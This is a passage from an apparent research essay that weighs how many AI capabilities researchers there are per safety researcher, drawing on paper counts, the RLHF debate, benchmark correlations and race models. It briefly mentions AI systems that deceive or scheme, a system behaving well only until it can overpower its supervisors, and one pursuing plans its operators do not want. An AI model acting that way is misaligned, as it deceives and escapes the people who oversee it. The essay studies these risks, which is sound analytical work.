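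The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers) to 160 in 2023 (1.5%), 580 in 2024 (4.0%) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Safety papers grew by a factor of 38 from 2020 to 2025, while other papers grew by a factor of 2.7. The ratio of other papers to safety papers therefore fell from about 203 to about 15, roughly a fourteenth of its starting level.

The direction of that change is solid, but its size depends on the least reliable label in the study. According to Silva, before the side notes were removed, the share was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher in every year, which matters far more for the 0.5% figure than for the 6.4% figure. With the side notes included, the ratio would have fallen from between 39 and 49 to 1 in 2020 to about 11 to 1 in 2025, roughly a fourfold improvement. The 2020 figure is also sensitive to small errors. If the models missed just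 ten safety papers that year, the ratio was 157 to 1, not 203 to 1.

Silva also defines safety narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse and catastrophe. Silva classifies work on the robustness of ordinary image classifiers as reliability, and most work on social bias as ethics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used a broader definition for many of the same conferences. Silva matched 1,882 of the papers it labelled as safety, and only 27% of them were in Silva's safety class. Nearly all the rest were split about equally between reliability and general machine learning, with a tenth in ethics.

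The ratio improved less if safety is defined broadly enough to include ethics papers. These papers cover systems such as a hospital algorithm that refers too few Black patients for treatment, which most people would consider seriously harmful. Ethics papers grew much more slowly than safety papers, from 318 in 2020 (4.6% of accepted papers) to 1,213 in 2025 (6.0%). If they count as safety, the ratio fell from about 19:1 to about 7:1.

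Silva argues that AI safety has pushed aside the harms AI does to Black people. None of the 2,182 safety papers mentions Black communities in its abstract, and only 11% mention harm to people or social groups. Someone making this argument might be tempted to exaggerate safety's rise, but the study's narrow definition of safety works against that by keeping the number of safety papers down.

### What the new safety papers are about

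Three topics make up 72% of Silva's safety papers: interpretability (761 papers), red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses (422), and alignment training (398). Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, are mainly about the dangers that people who quote the ratio tend to worry about most. There were nearly 2,500 other papers for each of these. Of the 28, 14 study scheming and deception, 11 test for dangerous capabilities, 2 study control (limiting the damage a misaligned model could do), and 1 studies biological risk.

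That comparison is too harsh. Each paper has only one main topic, so a paper that uses interpretability to catch a model lying may count as interpretability. Another 113 papers deal with scalable oversight, which means supervising systems whose work people can't fully check. But the fall from 203 to 15 doesn't show progress on every safety problem. The conferences had about 6 theoretical papers on agents and alignment in 2020 and about 8 in 2025, while nearly tripling in size, so the ratio for that kind of research more than doubled.

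The mix of safety papers has also changed. Interpretability and related work fell from 56% in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while work on attacks, defences, alignment training and risk testing rose from 18% to 60% as chatbots became available to study.

### Other counts of papers

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a separate project, covers three of the same conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) and extends the series to 2026. It uses a language model to classify 55,794 papers and finds 2,328 on safety. The share rises from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. The table gives the number of non-safety papers per safety paper, calculated from both sets of counts.

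| Year | Ten conferences (Silva) | Three conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | no data | 299 |
| 2020 | 203 | 140 |
| 2023 | 66 | 65 |
| 2024 | 24 | 23 |
| 2025 | 15 | 15 |
| 2026 | no data | 11 |

The 2026 figure leaves out NeurIPS, which had not yet happened, but the omission probably makes little difference because the three conferences have had similar shares of safety papers. Almost all the improvement since 2022 was rapid. The three-conference ratio was still about 103 to 1 in 2022, and it fell most between 2023 and 2024.

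The close match from 2023 onwards is less reassuring than it looks. Both projects used DeepSeek models, nearly identical classes, and only titles and abstracts, so they would tend to make the same mistakes. They also agree less on topics. The three-conference project found 55 papers on dangerous-capability tests, five times as many as Silva, and its two extra years, 2019 and 2026, are unlikely to account for all of the difference. Still, the two groups got almost the same trend despite having opposite attitudes to AI safety. The three-conference project had support from BlueDot, which trains people to work on AI safety, and its authors plainly want the field to grow.

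ETO's data are more independent. It trained its own classifier, used a very broad definition of safety, and searched far beyond the big conferences. Between 2017 and 2022, its count of safety articles grew 315% while all AI articles grew 121%, so the ratio of all AI articles to safety articles fell by nearly half. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, safety articles grew 312% between 2018 and 2023 but still made up only about 2% of AI research, or about 49 other articles for each safety article.

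The ratio improved more in China than in the United States. According to ETO's *AI safety*, the number of AI safety articles grew 66% in the United States and 365% in China between 2019 and 2024. Over the same years, by ETO's count, the number of all AI articles grew 35% in the United States and 119% in China. The ratio therefore fell by about a fifth in the United States and by more than half in China. These figures cover only English-language articles, so they may miss much Chinese work, both on safety and on AI generally.

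Even this modest improvement depends on comparing safety with AI research of every kind. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that the number of articles on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, grew 886% between 2019 and 2024. If safety articles grew about 312% over those years, as they did from 2018 to 2023, then the number of language-model articles per safety article rose by a factor of about 2.4. Many of those articles only apply language models to fields such as medicine or law, and many of their authors had switched from other kinds of AI. But the frontier labs build language models, so a comparison with all AI research makes the trend look better for safety than it is.

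### Why papers and headcounts disagree

Between 2020 and 2025, the number of safety papers at Silva's ten conferences grew 38-fold. McAleese's count of technical FTEs would have grown about 2.6-fold at 21% a year. Safety researchers can't have become fifteen times as productive, so most of the new papers must come from people McAleese doesn't count.

The three-conference project has direct evidence for this. It searched the full text of safety papers for links to known safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and found one in 5 of 9 papers from 2019 but only 150 of 954 from 2026. The project estimates that the search missed about a tenth of the links to organisations, far too few to explain the fall. The organisations McAleese lists are publishing more every year, but researchers elsewhere are publishing far more.

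Many of these authors probably spend little of their time on safety. In Roytburg and Miller's collection of safety and ethics papers, only 22% of authors wrote more than one paper. The collection has 3.2 authors per paper, and at that rate Silva's 1,282 safety papers in 2025 would have had about 4,100 authors. If each spent a tenth of a working year on safety, they would add up to 410 FTEs, fewer than McAleese found at specialist organisations. So a paper count can grow a lot when thousands of people each try one safety project, even if the number of full-time researchers stays the same.

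Some of the growth may come from researchers describing similar work differently. In 2019, a researcher studying how a network stores grammar might have presented the work as linguistics, while today she might begin the abstract with the need to understand powerful AI. Silva's rules count interpretability work as safety if it gives general insight into how models reason, even if it studies only toy models. The models that labelled the papers were given only the title and abstract. Nobody has measured how much of the increase this explains. One test would be to take papers on the same technical question from 2019 and 2025, remove the sentences about motivation, and see whether the gap in safety labels disappears.

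Unpublished work distorts the paper counts on both sides. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) noted in *AI safety*, an early statistical study of the field, that a considerable amount of safety research appeared only in blogs or as unreviewed drafts, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute kept most of its work private for security reasons. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found only 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI in two and a half years for *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They warned that a company might withhold safety results that would help competitors or attackers, or might skip writing a paper to save effort.

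Labs have an even stronger reason to hide capabilities research, since it is what they sell. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities. They found signs that public research fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and they cite reporting that Google DeepMind may be publishing less to protect its competitive position. Under their broad definition, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', or about 5 other papers for each safety paper at the companies and 7 at the universities. Judged by published papers alone, the companies look more careful than the universities.

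Selective publishing could produce that result by itself. Suppose a lab writes 100 capabilities papers and 10 safety papers a year and publishes all of them. If it starts withholding 60 of the capabilities papers each year, its published ratio drops from 10:1 to 4:1 even though its researchers are doing the same work.

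## What happens to the ratio when safety and capabilities work overlap?

The ratio counts each researcher as working on either capabilities or safety, but work on one can advance the other. A method developed to make models safer can also make them more useful, and a more capable model may make fewer dangerous mistakes. When safety researchers are heavily outnumbered, counting the spillover from safety work into capabilities barely changes the ratio, but counting even a little spillover in the other direction can change it a great deal.

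### The dispute over human feedback

The best-known case of safety work that advanced capabilities is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick which of a model's answers they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences and scores new answers. Developers then train the first model, by trial and error, to give answers that score highly. This can teach a chatbot to refuse to help with a crime, but it also makes the chatbot better at whatever else people like, such as writing clear summaries and working code.

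Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He recalled that before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they weren't interested in what would go wrong once it worked. For example, a person may approve an answer that looks good but is wrong, and a system might behave well only until it can overpower its supervisors. Some proposed remedies, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, build directly on RLHF. Christiano therefore wanted a basic version working first.

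He also thought the downside was small. In his view, training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered to their products. He "wildly" guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

Critics pointed to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released two months before Christiano wrote. One argued in the comments that RLHF was the main reason for ChatGPT's success, and that ChatGPT had brought roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI and started a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano replied that ChatGPT took off because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought people would have noticed soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

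When Christiano and the critic estimated the size of the effect, their views were closer than they had sounded. Christiano guessed that the release of ChatGPT brought AGI one to four weeks closer, while the critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks. The critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, so by the critic's estimate, RLHF brought AGI at least four to eight weeks closer.

Much of the remaining disagreement was about what companies would have done without RLHF. The critic saw Microsoft's Bing chatbot as early evidence. Microsoft seemed to have trained it without RLHF, and it behaved so badly that the critic considered it commercially unviable. Christiano thought Microsoft had just trained it poorly, because it repeated itself more than older models that also lacked RLHF. Bing is weak evidence for either side, since it was an outsider's guess that Microsoft skipped RLHF.

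*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* disputes that someone else would have developed RLHF just as soon. It argues that machine learning isn't an efficient market, because few researchers work at the cutting edge and they faced little commercial pressure before ChatGPT. This is a fair objection to claims that the timing made no difference. But if others would have developed RLHF soon afterwards, developing it early also gained little time for the safety research that builds on it. Christiano admitted that much of this research needed far larger models than he had expected, so people could have waited. This weakens his case for the benefits, but even the critic's estimate of the harm is a matter of months.

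### Judging safety research by its side effects

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed that safety researchers judge such cases by measuring how much a method improves safety and how much it improves general capabilities, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. They call unintended gains in general capabilities "capabilities externalities".

Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to improve what they call the safety-capabilities ratio, which describes what a method does to a model, not how many people work on each side. A higher value is better. Suppose a model notices 60% of unusual inputs and answers 70% of ordinary questions correctly. A method that raises the first figure to 75% without changing the second clearly makes the model safer. A much larger model might also notice 75% of unusual inputs, but answer 85% of questions correctly. Its overall effect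 on safety is harder to judge, because the extra ability could help someone do harm.

RLHF does poorly on this test because people prefer smarter models. Research on truthfulness gets a mixed result. A truthful model needs to be accurate, know how confident it should be, and report what it believes. Hendrycks and Mazeika class accuracy as a capability and suggest that safety researchers work on the other two. They also give an example of progress on safety alone. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at noticing unfamiliar images, but some methods improve this ability with little change in accuracy.

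They advise more cautious researchers to avoid capabilities externalities altogether. Christiano has argued elsewhere against a rule this strict. He would rather have ten units of safety progress with one unit of capabilities progress than one unit of safety progress with none. Instead of a ratio, he would use a subtraction:

value of the work = safety progress − X × acceleration of capabilities

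A project that produces ten units of safety progress and one unit of acceleration is worth 10 − X, where X is the harm from one unit of acceleration, measured in units of safety progress. A project that produces one unit of safety progress and no acceleration is worth 1, so the first project is better if X is below 9.

The subtraction is the better guide in principle, because a tiny safety gain with no side effects has an infinite ratio but little value. But nobody knows X, and people who want to do a project will be tempted to pick a low value for it. A commenter on *a note about differential technological development* warned that this kind of reasoning can justify any conclusion, since most of the ways the research might help alignment haven't happened yet. The strict rule is harder to manipulate. It is most useful for choosing between projects with similar safety benefits, and least useful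 for deciding whether to drop a project that could solve a major safety problem.

### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Hendrycks and Mazeika later joined a larger group to test how far common safety benchmarks overlap with general capabilities (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024, *Safetywashing*). The group took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as maths, medicine and common sense, and put them on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that captured the most variation between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's overall capabilities score.

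They then ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. At 100%, a more capable model always has a better safety score, and at −100% it always has a worse one. They reversed the scores on some benchmarks so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
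|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving good answers in conversation | 79% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 78% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get round restrictions | −31% |
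| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By this standard, the top five safety benchmarks in the table track general capability as closely as ordinary capability benchmarks do. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks have this problem. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting general progress as progress on safety.

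The choice of metric can matter as much as the subject. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, 70% of them are right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy on a general-knowledge test, because it also improves when a model gets more answers right. A measure of only the gap between confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 20%.

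With only 26 models, many of them closely related, the less extreme correlations are uncertain. A measured correlation of 40%, the cutoff for "low", is compatible with a true value anywhere from nearly zero to almost 70%. The high correlations are much more certain, but they all describe models from 2024 or earlier and can change. ANLI, a reading test designed to fool the language models of its day, may once have measured something separate from capability, but its correlation had reached 81.5% by the time of the study. The study recommends rechecking benchmarks as training methods change.

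A high correlation shows that models get better safety scores as they become more capable, either because they are safer or because the benchmark doesn't measure safety. It doesn't show that safety researchers are advancing capabilities. GPQA is essentially a science exam, so a high score is poor evidence that a model is safe. Its makers intended it for experiments on supervising AI, in which researchers can keep the same model and change how people oversee it. A correlation across different models is weak evidence about those experiments. Ren and colleagues reply that people tend to drop such careful practices once a benchmark becomes popular.

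### When capabilities work makes systems safer

Some capabilities work makes systems safer. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of pretraining, where a model learns from a large body of general data before it learns a specific task. Pretraining makes models more accurate and also helps them cope with unusual inputs. A system that understands the world better is less likely to cause harm by accident, and one that plans further ahead may avoid steps it can't undo. Better instruction following also improves alignment in the strict sense, because the system does more of what its operators intend. When the labs say that safety work is spread across their teams, they are probably referring in part to work like this.

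The same improvements can create danger. A model that follows instructions well will also follow a criminal's, unless someone has trained it to refuse. A system that plans further ahead is better at avoiding irreversible mistakes, but also better at carrying out a long plan that its operators don't want.

Christiano accepts that smarter systems make fewer accidental errors, but he worries most about systems that deliberately cause harm. To assess that danger, he argues, we should ask how safe a system is at a given level of capability. Making AI smarter sooner doesn't help, because the weaker systems couldn't have caused a catastrophe. On this view, capabilities work contributes to safety only if it makes systems safer than others of equal capability.

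Better research tools are another possible spillover. Suppose a new coding assistant lets someone who studies the inside of neural networks run an experiment in a day instead of a week. That helps safety, but the assistant may help a colleague who trains larger models just as much.

More capable models also give safety researchers more realistic things to study, and Christiano expects most of the useful safety work to happen on systems much closer to being dangerous. But he is wary of building larger models early for this purpose, because much of the easy research on them could wait until they arrive anyway. Hendrycks and Mazeika agree that safety researchers can leave building more capable models to the rest of the field, which will do it with or without their help.

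### The arithmetic of spillovers

The formulas below are simple bookkeeping and don't come from any of these studies. Suppose each safety researcher also contributes as much to capabilities as k average capabilities researchers. Total capabilities effort is then C + kS, and the effective ratio is:

(C + kS) ÷ S = C/S + k

With 10,000 capabilities researchers and 100 safety researchers, the ratio is 100 to 1. If every safety researcher also does the work of a full capabilities researcher, so that k is 1, the ratio rises only to 101 to 1.

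Now suppose that a fraction a of capabilities effort also serves safety. The capabilities total stays the same, but total safety effort is S + aC, so the effective ratio is:

C ÷ (S + aC)

If a is 1%, the 10,000 capabilities researchers contribute as much to safety as 100 full-time safety researchers. That doubles the safety effort and halves the ratio to 50 to 1. The table also shows a starting ratio of 16 to 1, close to the estimate for technical staff at the frontier labs under a broad definition of safety.

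| Spillover | Starting at 100 to 1 | Starting at 16 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety to capabilities, k = 0.1 | 100.1 | 16.1 |
| Safety to capabilities, k = 1 | 101 | 17 |
| Safety to capabilities, k = 10 | 110 | 26 |
| Capabilities to safety, a = 0.1% | 91 | 15.7 |
| Capabilities to safety, a = 1% | 50 | 13.8 |
| Capabilities to safety, a = 10% | 9.1 | 6.2 |

At 100 to 1, a very small amount of capabilities work that helps safety cancels a large spillover from safety work into capabilities. If k is 1, the ratio returns to 100 to 1 when a is 0.01%, the equivalent of one extra safety researcher. At 16 to 1, k matters more because safety researchers are a larger share of the total.

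The average value of k can hide a few very influential people. If AI progress depended equally on 10,000 capabilities researchers, each would contribute 0.01% of it. Christiano's guess of a few tenths of a percent, taken as 0.3%, would make his contribution equal to that of 30 average capabilities researchers. If he were one of 100 safety researchers and the others contributed nothing to capabilities, the average k would be 0.3 and the ratio would rise from 100 to 100.3. Work that changes the ratio this little could still bring dangerous AI closer by days or weeks, so the ratio is a poor way to judge whether a particular safety project does harm.

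For the ratio itself, the most important number to measure is a. The benchmark correlations aren't enough to estimate it, because they don't show how many hours of capabilities work made models safer, or whether those models were safer than others of equal ability. A lab could make a rough estimate by randomly sampling its capabilities projects, checking whether each made models safer at the same level of capability, and adding up the staff hours. Outsiders could do this only for published work.

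The value of a could even be negative. More capable models had worse scores for sycophancy and weapons knowledge, so capabilities work can leave safety researchers with more to fix. If the 10,000 capabilities researchers create enough new problems to occupy 50 of the 100 safety researchers, only 50 are left to work on the original problems, and the effective ratio is 200 to 1.

Hours also differ in how much they reduce catastrophic risk. An engineer who stops a model from inventing legal citations makes it more reliable but probably does little to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose 10% of capabilities effort improves reliability in ways like this. Counting those hours in full as safety work would lower the ratio from 100 to 1 to about 9 to 1. If each hour does only a hundredth as much to prevent catastrophe as an hour of dedicated safety research, a is 0.1% and the ratio is about 91 to 1.

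The count of safety researchers needs the same adjustment. If half of the 100 safety researchers work on problems unrelated to catastrophe, the ratio for catastrophic risk is 200 to 1 before accounting for any spillovers.

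## When does the ratio decide whether safety research finishes in time?

Whether safety research finishes in time depends on both the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers and the ratio of remaining capabilities work to remaining safety work. If building dangerous AI takes 1,000 times as much work as making it safe, the safety work will finish first even with 100 capabilities researchers for each safety researcher. If both take the same amount of work, the safety work will finish too late even with only two capabilities researchers for each safety researcher.

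### A race between two finish lines

In the simplest model of this race, capabilities researchers need K more person-years to build an AI system that could cause a catastrophe if safety problems remain unsolved. Safety researchers need D more person-years to solve those problems well enough. The model is only an illustration, and the values of K and D below are invented.

With constant staffs of C and S, the capabilities work takes K ÷ C years and the safety work takes D ÷ S years. Safety finishes first when D ÷ S is smaller than K ÷ C, which rearranges to:

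C/S < K/D

Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 100 safety researchers, and dangerous AI will take another 100,000 person-years of capabilities work. It will arrive in ten years, and by then the safety researchers will have put in 1,000 person-years. If adequate safety needs 900 person-years, they will finish a year early, but if it needs 2,000, they will be half done. So at a ratio of 100 to 1, safety research finishes first only if the remaining capabilities work is more than 100 times as large as the remaining safety work.

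The same condition holds if both staffs grow at the same rate. At 25% growth a year, the capabilities researchers finish in about 5.3 years instead of ten, and the safety researchers reach their 1,000 person-years at the same time. Growth does shorten the delay if one side finishes later than the other. If safety research needs 2,000 person-years, it finishes ten years late with constant staffs and a little over two years late with growing ones.

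Small differences in growth don't matter much either. Suppose the number of capabilities researchers grows by 24% a year, like the conference papers in Silva's study, and the number of safety researchers by 21%, like McAleese's FTEs. If the ratio starts at 100 to 1, capabilities researchers would do about 117 times as much work as safety researchers over the next ten years. That is worse than 100 times as much, but the difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty about K/D.

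Counting capabilities researchers more narrowly lowers the ratio but doesn't by itself give safety research more time. Suppose only one in ten of the 10,000 advances the state of the art. The ratio falls from 100 to 1 to 10 to 1, but K falls too, because the other 9,000 people's work never brought dangerous AI closer. The 1,000 who do advance the state of the art need 10,000 person-years, so dangerous AI still arrives in ten years, and K/D has dropped by the same factor of ten as C/S. Different definitions give ratios that vary by a factor of about thirty, but much of that variation would cancel out if people measured the remaining work with the same definitions. A ratio based on one definition can't be compared with a threshold based on another.

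People could reasonably disagree about K/D by several factors of ten. It could be high because rival labs keep their methods secret and repeat each other's work, which adds person-years to K, while safety researchers publish more of what they find. It could be low because some safety problems may appear only in systems close to the dangerous level, and a new way of building AI could make years of safety work obsolete. In Gooen and Shovelain's invented example, K/D is only 1/100, so safety research would need more than 100 researchers for every capabilities researcher to finish in time.

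D is especially hard to estimate because nobody knows what an adequate solution would look like. K has a different problem, since some progress in capabilities comes from cheaper and faster chips rather than from researchers. If chips alone determined the arrival date, the number of capabilities researchers wouldn't matter.

### What halving the ratio is worth

Since nobody knows K/D, it makes more sense to estimate the probability that safety research finishes first. Suppose someone's median estimate of K/D is 100, and they could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of K/D follows a bell curve, can describe this uncertainty. If the standard deviation is a factor of ten, there is about a 68% chance that K/D lies between 10 and 1,000.

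Safety finishes first if K/D turns out to be higher than C/S, so:

chance that safety finishes first = Φ(log₁₀(median K/D ÷ C/S))

Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its middle. At a ratio of 50 to 1, the median is twice the ratio. The base-10 logarithm of 2 is about 0.30, and Φ(0.30) is about 62%. The table gives the chance for three medians.

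| Capabilities researchers per safety researcher | Median K/D of 10 | Median K/D of 100 | Median K/D of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 84% | 98% |
| 50 | 24% | 62% | 90% |
| 100 | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| 200 | 10% | 38% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 16% | 50% |

With a median of 100, halving the ratio from 100:1 to 50:1 raises the chance that safety research finishes in time from 50% to 62%, and doubling it to 200:1 lowers the chance to 38%. Twelve percentage points is a lot to gain from doubling a field of 100 people, but it is much less than the 25 points gained if halving the ratio halved the risk.

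The gain from halving the ratio also depends on how uncertain K/D is. If the standard deviation is a factor of three instead of ten, halving the ratio raises the chance that safety research finishes in time from 50% to about 74%. If it is a factor of 100, the chance rises only to 56%. Someone who is confident that the race is close should therefore expect more from changing the ratio than someone who has almost no idea how hard either problem is.

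The chance of catastrophe also depends on what happens after one side finishes first. Suppose it is 20% if capabilities finish first and 2% if safety does. With a median K/D of 100, the overall chance is 11% at a ratio of 100 to 1, about 9% at 50 to 1 and about 13% at 200 to 1. Lowering the chance of a global catastrophe by two percentage points would justify a great deal of hiring. But with the ratio still at 100 to 1, the chance is 17% if the median K/D is 10 and 5% if it is 1,000. In this example, beliefs about the difficulty of the two problems affect the estimate far more than doubling or halving the ratio does.

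Better headcounts wouldn't help much either. If the ratio were uncertain by a factor of three, and K/D by a factor of ten, the combined uncertainty would be a factor of about 13. Counting every researcher perfectly would only reduce that to a factor of ten.

The model is more useful for judging changes than for judging the present level of danger. Suppose two people agree that the ratio is 100 to 1 and assume the same factor-of-ten uncertainty, but one thinks safety research has an 80% chance of finishing first and the other thinks it has a 20% chance. The first must believe that the median K/D is about 700, and the second that it is about 14. Counting researchers won't settle their disagreement, because they already agree on the ratio.

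### When researchers get in each other's way

So far, this section has assumed that 100 researchers work 100 times as fast as one. In practice, two people may run the same experiment without knowing it, or one may have to wait for the other's result. Economists call this "stepping on toes". A common model makes the pace of research proportional to the number of researchers raised to a power p. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace if p is 1, but increases it by only about 41% if p is 1/2.

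Suppose p is 1/2 in both fields. The 10,000 capabilities researchers then work 100 times as fast as one researcher, and the 100 safety researchers work ten times as fast as one. Capabilities research has 100 times as many people but moves only ten times as fast as safety research. If the size of each job is now the number of years one researcher would need to do it alone, safety finishes first when the capabilities work is more than ten times as large as the safety work.

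Diminishing returns therefore make a bad ratio less damaging but harder to fix. Doubling the safety staff lowers the ratio in people from 100 to 50, but the ratio in pace only from 10 to about 7. Suppose the median K/D, in these new units, is 10, and the uncertainty is still a factor of ten. Doubling the safety staff then raises the chance that safety finishes first from 50% to 56%, compared with 62% without diminishing returns.

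When both fields have the same p, the ratio is still the only thing we need to know about staffing. That stops being true when returns differ. If the power is p for capabilities and q for safety, then:

ratio in pace = C^p ÷ S^q = (C/S)^p × S^(p − q)

The last term is 1 when p and q are equal. Otherwise, the size of the safety field matters as well as the ratio. With 10,000 capabilities researchers and 100 safety researchers, a p of 0.5 and a q of 0.75 give a ratio in pace of about 3.2:1. If both fields become ten times as large, the ratio in people is still 100:1, but the ratio in pace falls to about 1.8:1. If p is 0.75 and q is 0.5, the same growth raises the ratio in pace from 100:1 to 178:1.

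It isn't clear which of these is closer to the truth. Capabilities researchers might get in each other's way more, because there are so many of them sharing a limited supply of computers. Safety is a much smaller field, and McAleese found that the number of forum posts rises in step with the number of authors, which suggests little crowding. But safety researchers may depend on a few experienced supervisors and on access to a few frontier models, in which case new recruits would add little for some years.

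### Evidence on diminishing returns

Estimates of how fast returns diminish vary widely, and most are for the whole economy rather than AI. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, pooled earlier results because they differed so much. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, summarises their finding as fairly strong diminishing returns.

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists older estimates, several of them from patent data. Those that appear to measure the exponent on research effort range from 0.10 to 0.85. If capabilities researchers outnumbered safety researchers 100 to 1, capabilities research would move less than twice as fast as safety research at the low end of that range, and about 50 times as fast at the high end. Some of this spread may come from how output was measured, since patents, like forum posts, are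 a poor measure of progress.

Models of future AI progress usually assume a value in the middle. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a power of 3/4, taken from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who also assumed it. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of automation, uses a power of 0.4 for spending on software research, but one of its calculations uses 0.14 without explaining the difference. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses 0.5 for computing power and calls it part of a scenario rather than an estimate.

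The last column of this table applies each power to both fields.

| Source of the power | What it applies to | Power | 100 to 1 becomes, in pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | Researchers across the economy | 0.75 | about 32 to 1 |
| Gan | Computing power for AI research | 0.5 | 10 to 1 |
| *GATE* | Spending on AI software research | 0.4 | about 6 to 1 |
| *GATE*, in one calculation | Spending on AI software research | 0.14 | about 2 to 1 |

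Only the first row is about people. Returns on spending and computing power may be quite different from returns on headcount, because a lab can double its computers without doubling the number of people who have to coordinate.

Research can slow down because of crowding, where extra researchers get in each other's way, or because the remaining problems are harder. These causes are easy to confuse, but crowding lowers p, while harder problems raise K and D. Bloom's team had to assume there was no crowding when it estimated how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If it had assumed some crowding, its estimate of that rate from the same history would have been lower.

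*GATE* has a similar difficulty. It relies on a finding that the overall return to software research is about 1.25, which it defines as the exponent on research effort divided by a parameter for how quickly further improvements get harder. Its default values are 0.4 and 0.32. Values of 0.8 and 0.64 would also give 1.25, but a 100 to 1 advantage in researchers would then produce about a 40 to 1 advantage in pace instead of 6 to 1. The overall return is the best-measured number in this literature, but it doesn't determine how much a large headcount advantage increases the pace of research.

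Even the overall return is uncertain for AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that labs improved their software while their computing power was also growing fast, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but part of its value came from the hardware, because it gives large gains in big training runs and relatively small ones in small runs.

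If capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers 100 to 1, it seems defensible to estimate that capabilities research moves anywhere from 5 to 50 times as fast as safety research, but I would not put much weight on any single value.

### Models in which labs choose how careful to be

Nobody makes decisions in the race above. Capabilities researchers keep going until they finish, and whoever builds the dangerous system uses the safety results if they exist. Published race models mostly leave out researchers and are about how careful competing labs would choose to be.

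*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known early model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a precaution level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its precaution level, and the team with the highest score wins. A winner with a precaution level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

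How careful the teams are depends on how many there are, how much capability can vary between them, and how much each would hate to see another win. If teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, then:

chance of disaster = 1 − μ ÷ (e × n)

Here n is the number of teams, μ is the highest possible capability, and e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. Enmity is 0 if a team doesn't care who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If the formula gives a negative number, the risk is zero. With μ and e both at 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If the two teams know each other's capabilities, the risk is 67%, because a leader with a close rival cuts precautions to stay ahead.

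The safety input here is a level of precaution, not a number of researchers, so there is no C/S. Safety research could still matter by reducing the capability that teams give up to take precautions. If a new technique halved that loss for every team at a given level of precaution, it would have the same effect in the formula as doubling μ. The risk would fall from 50% to zero for two teams and from 80% to 60% for five. One such result could be worth more than the work of hundreds of researchers who make systems safer only by sacrificing more capability than any lab in a race will accept.

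*To regulate or not* (2019) uses an even simpler model. At every step of development, a team chooses whether to follow safety procedures, which cost money and slow it down, or ignore them. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people faced a similar choice, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. The participants had far less at stake than an AI company does, but the result fits the idea that a lab's precautions depend on its position in the race as well as its knowledge of safety.

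Computing power replaces precautions in the model by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. Each lab buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance makes a lab more likely to win but can make its system harder to keep safe. The odds that a lab avoids a disaster are:

odds of safety = constant × (safety compute)^α ÷ (performance compute)^(θβ)

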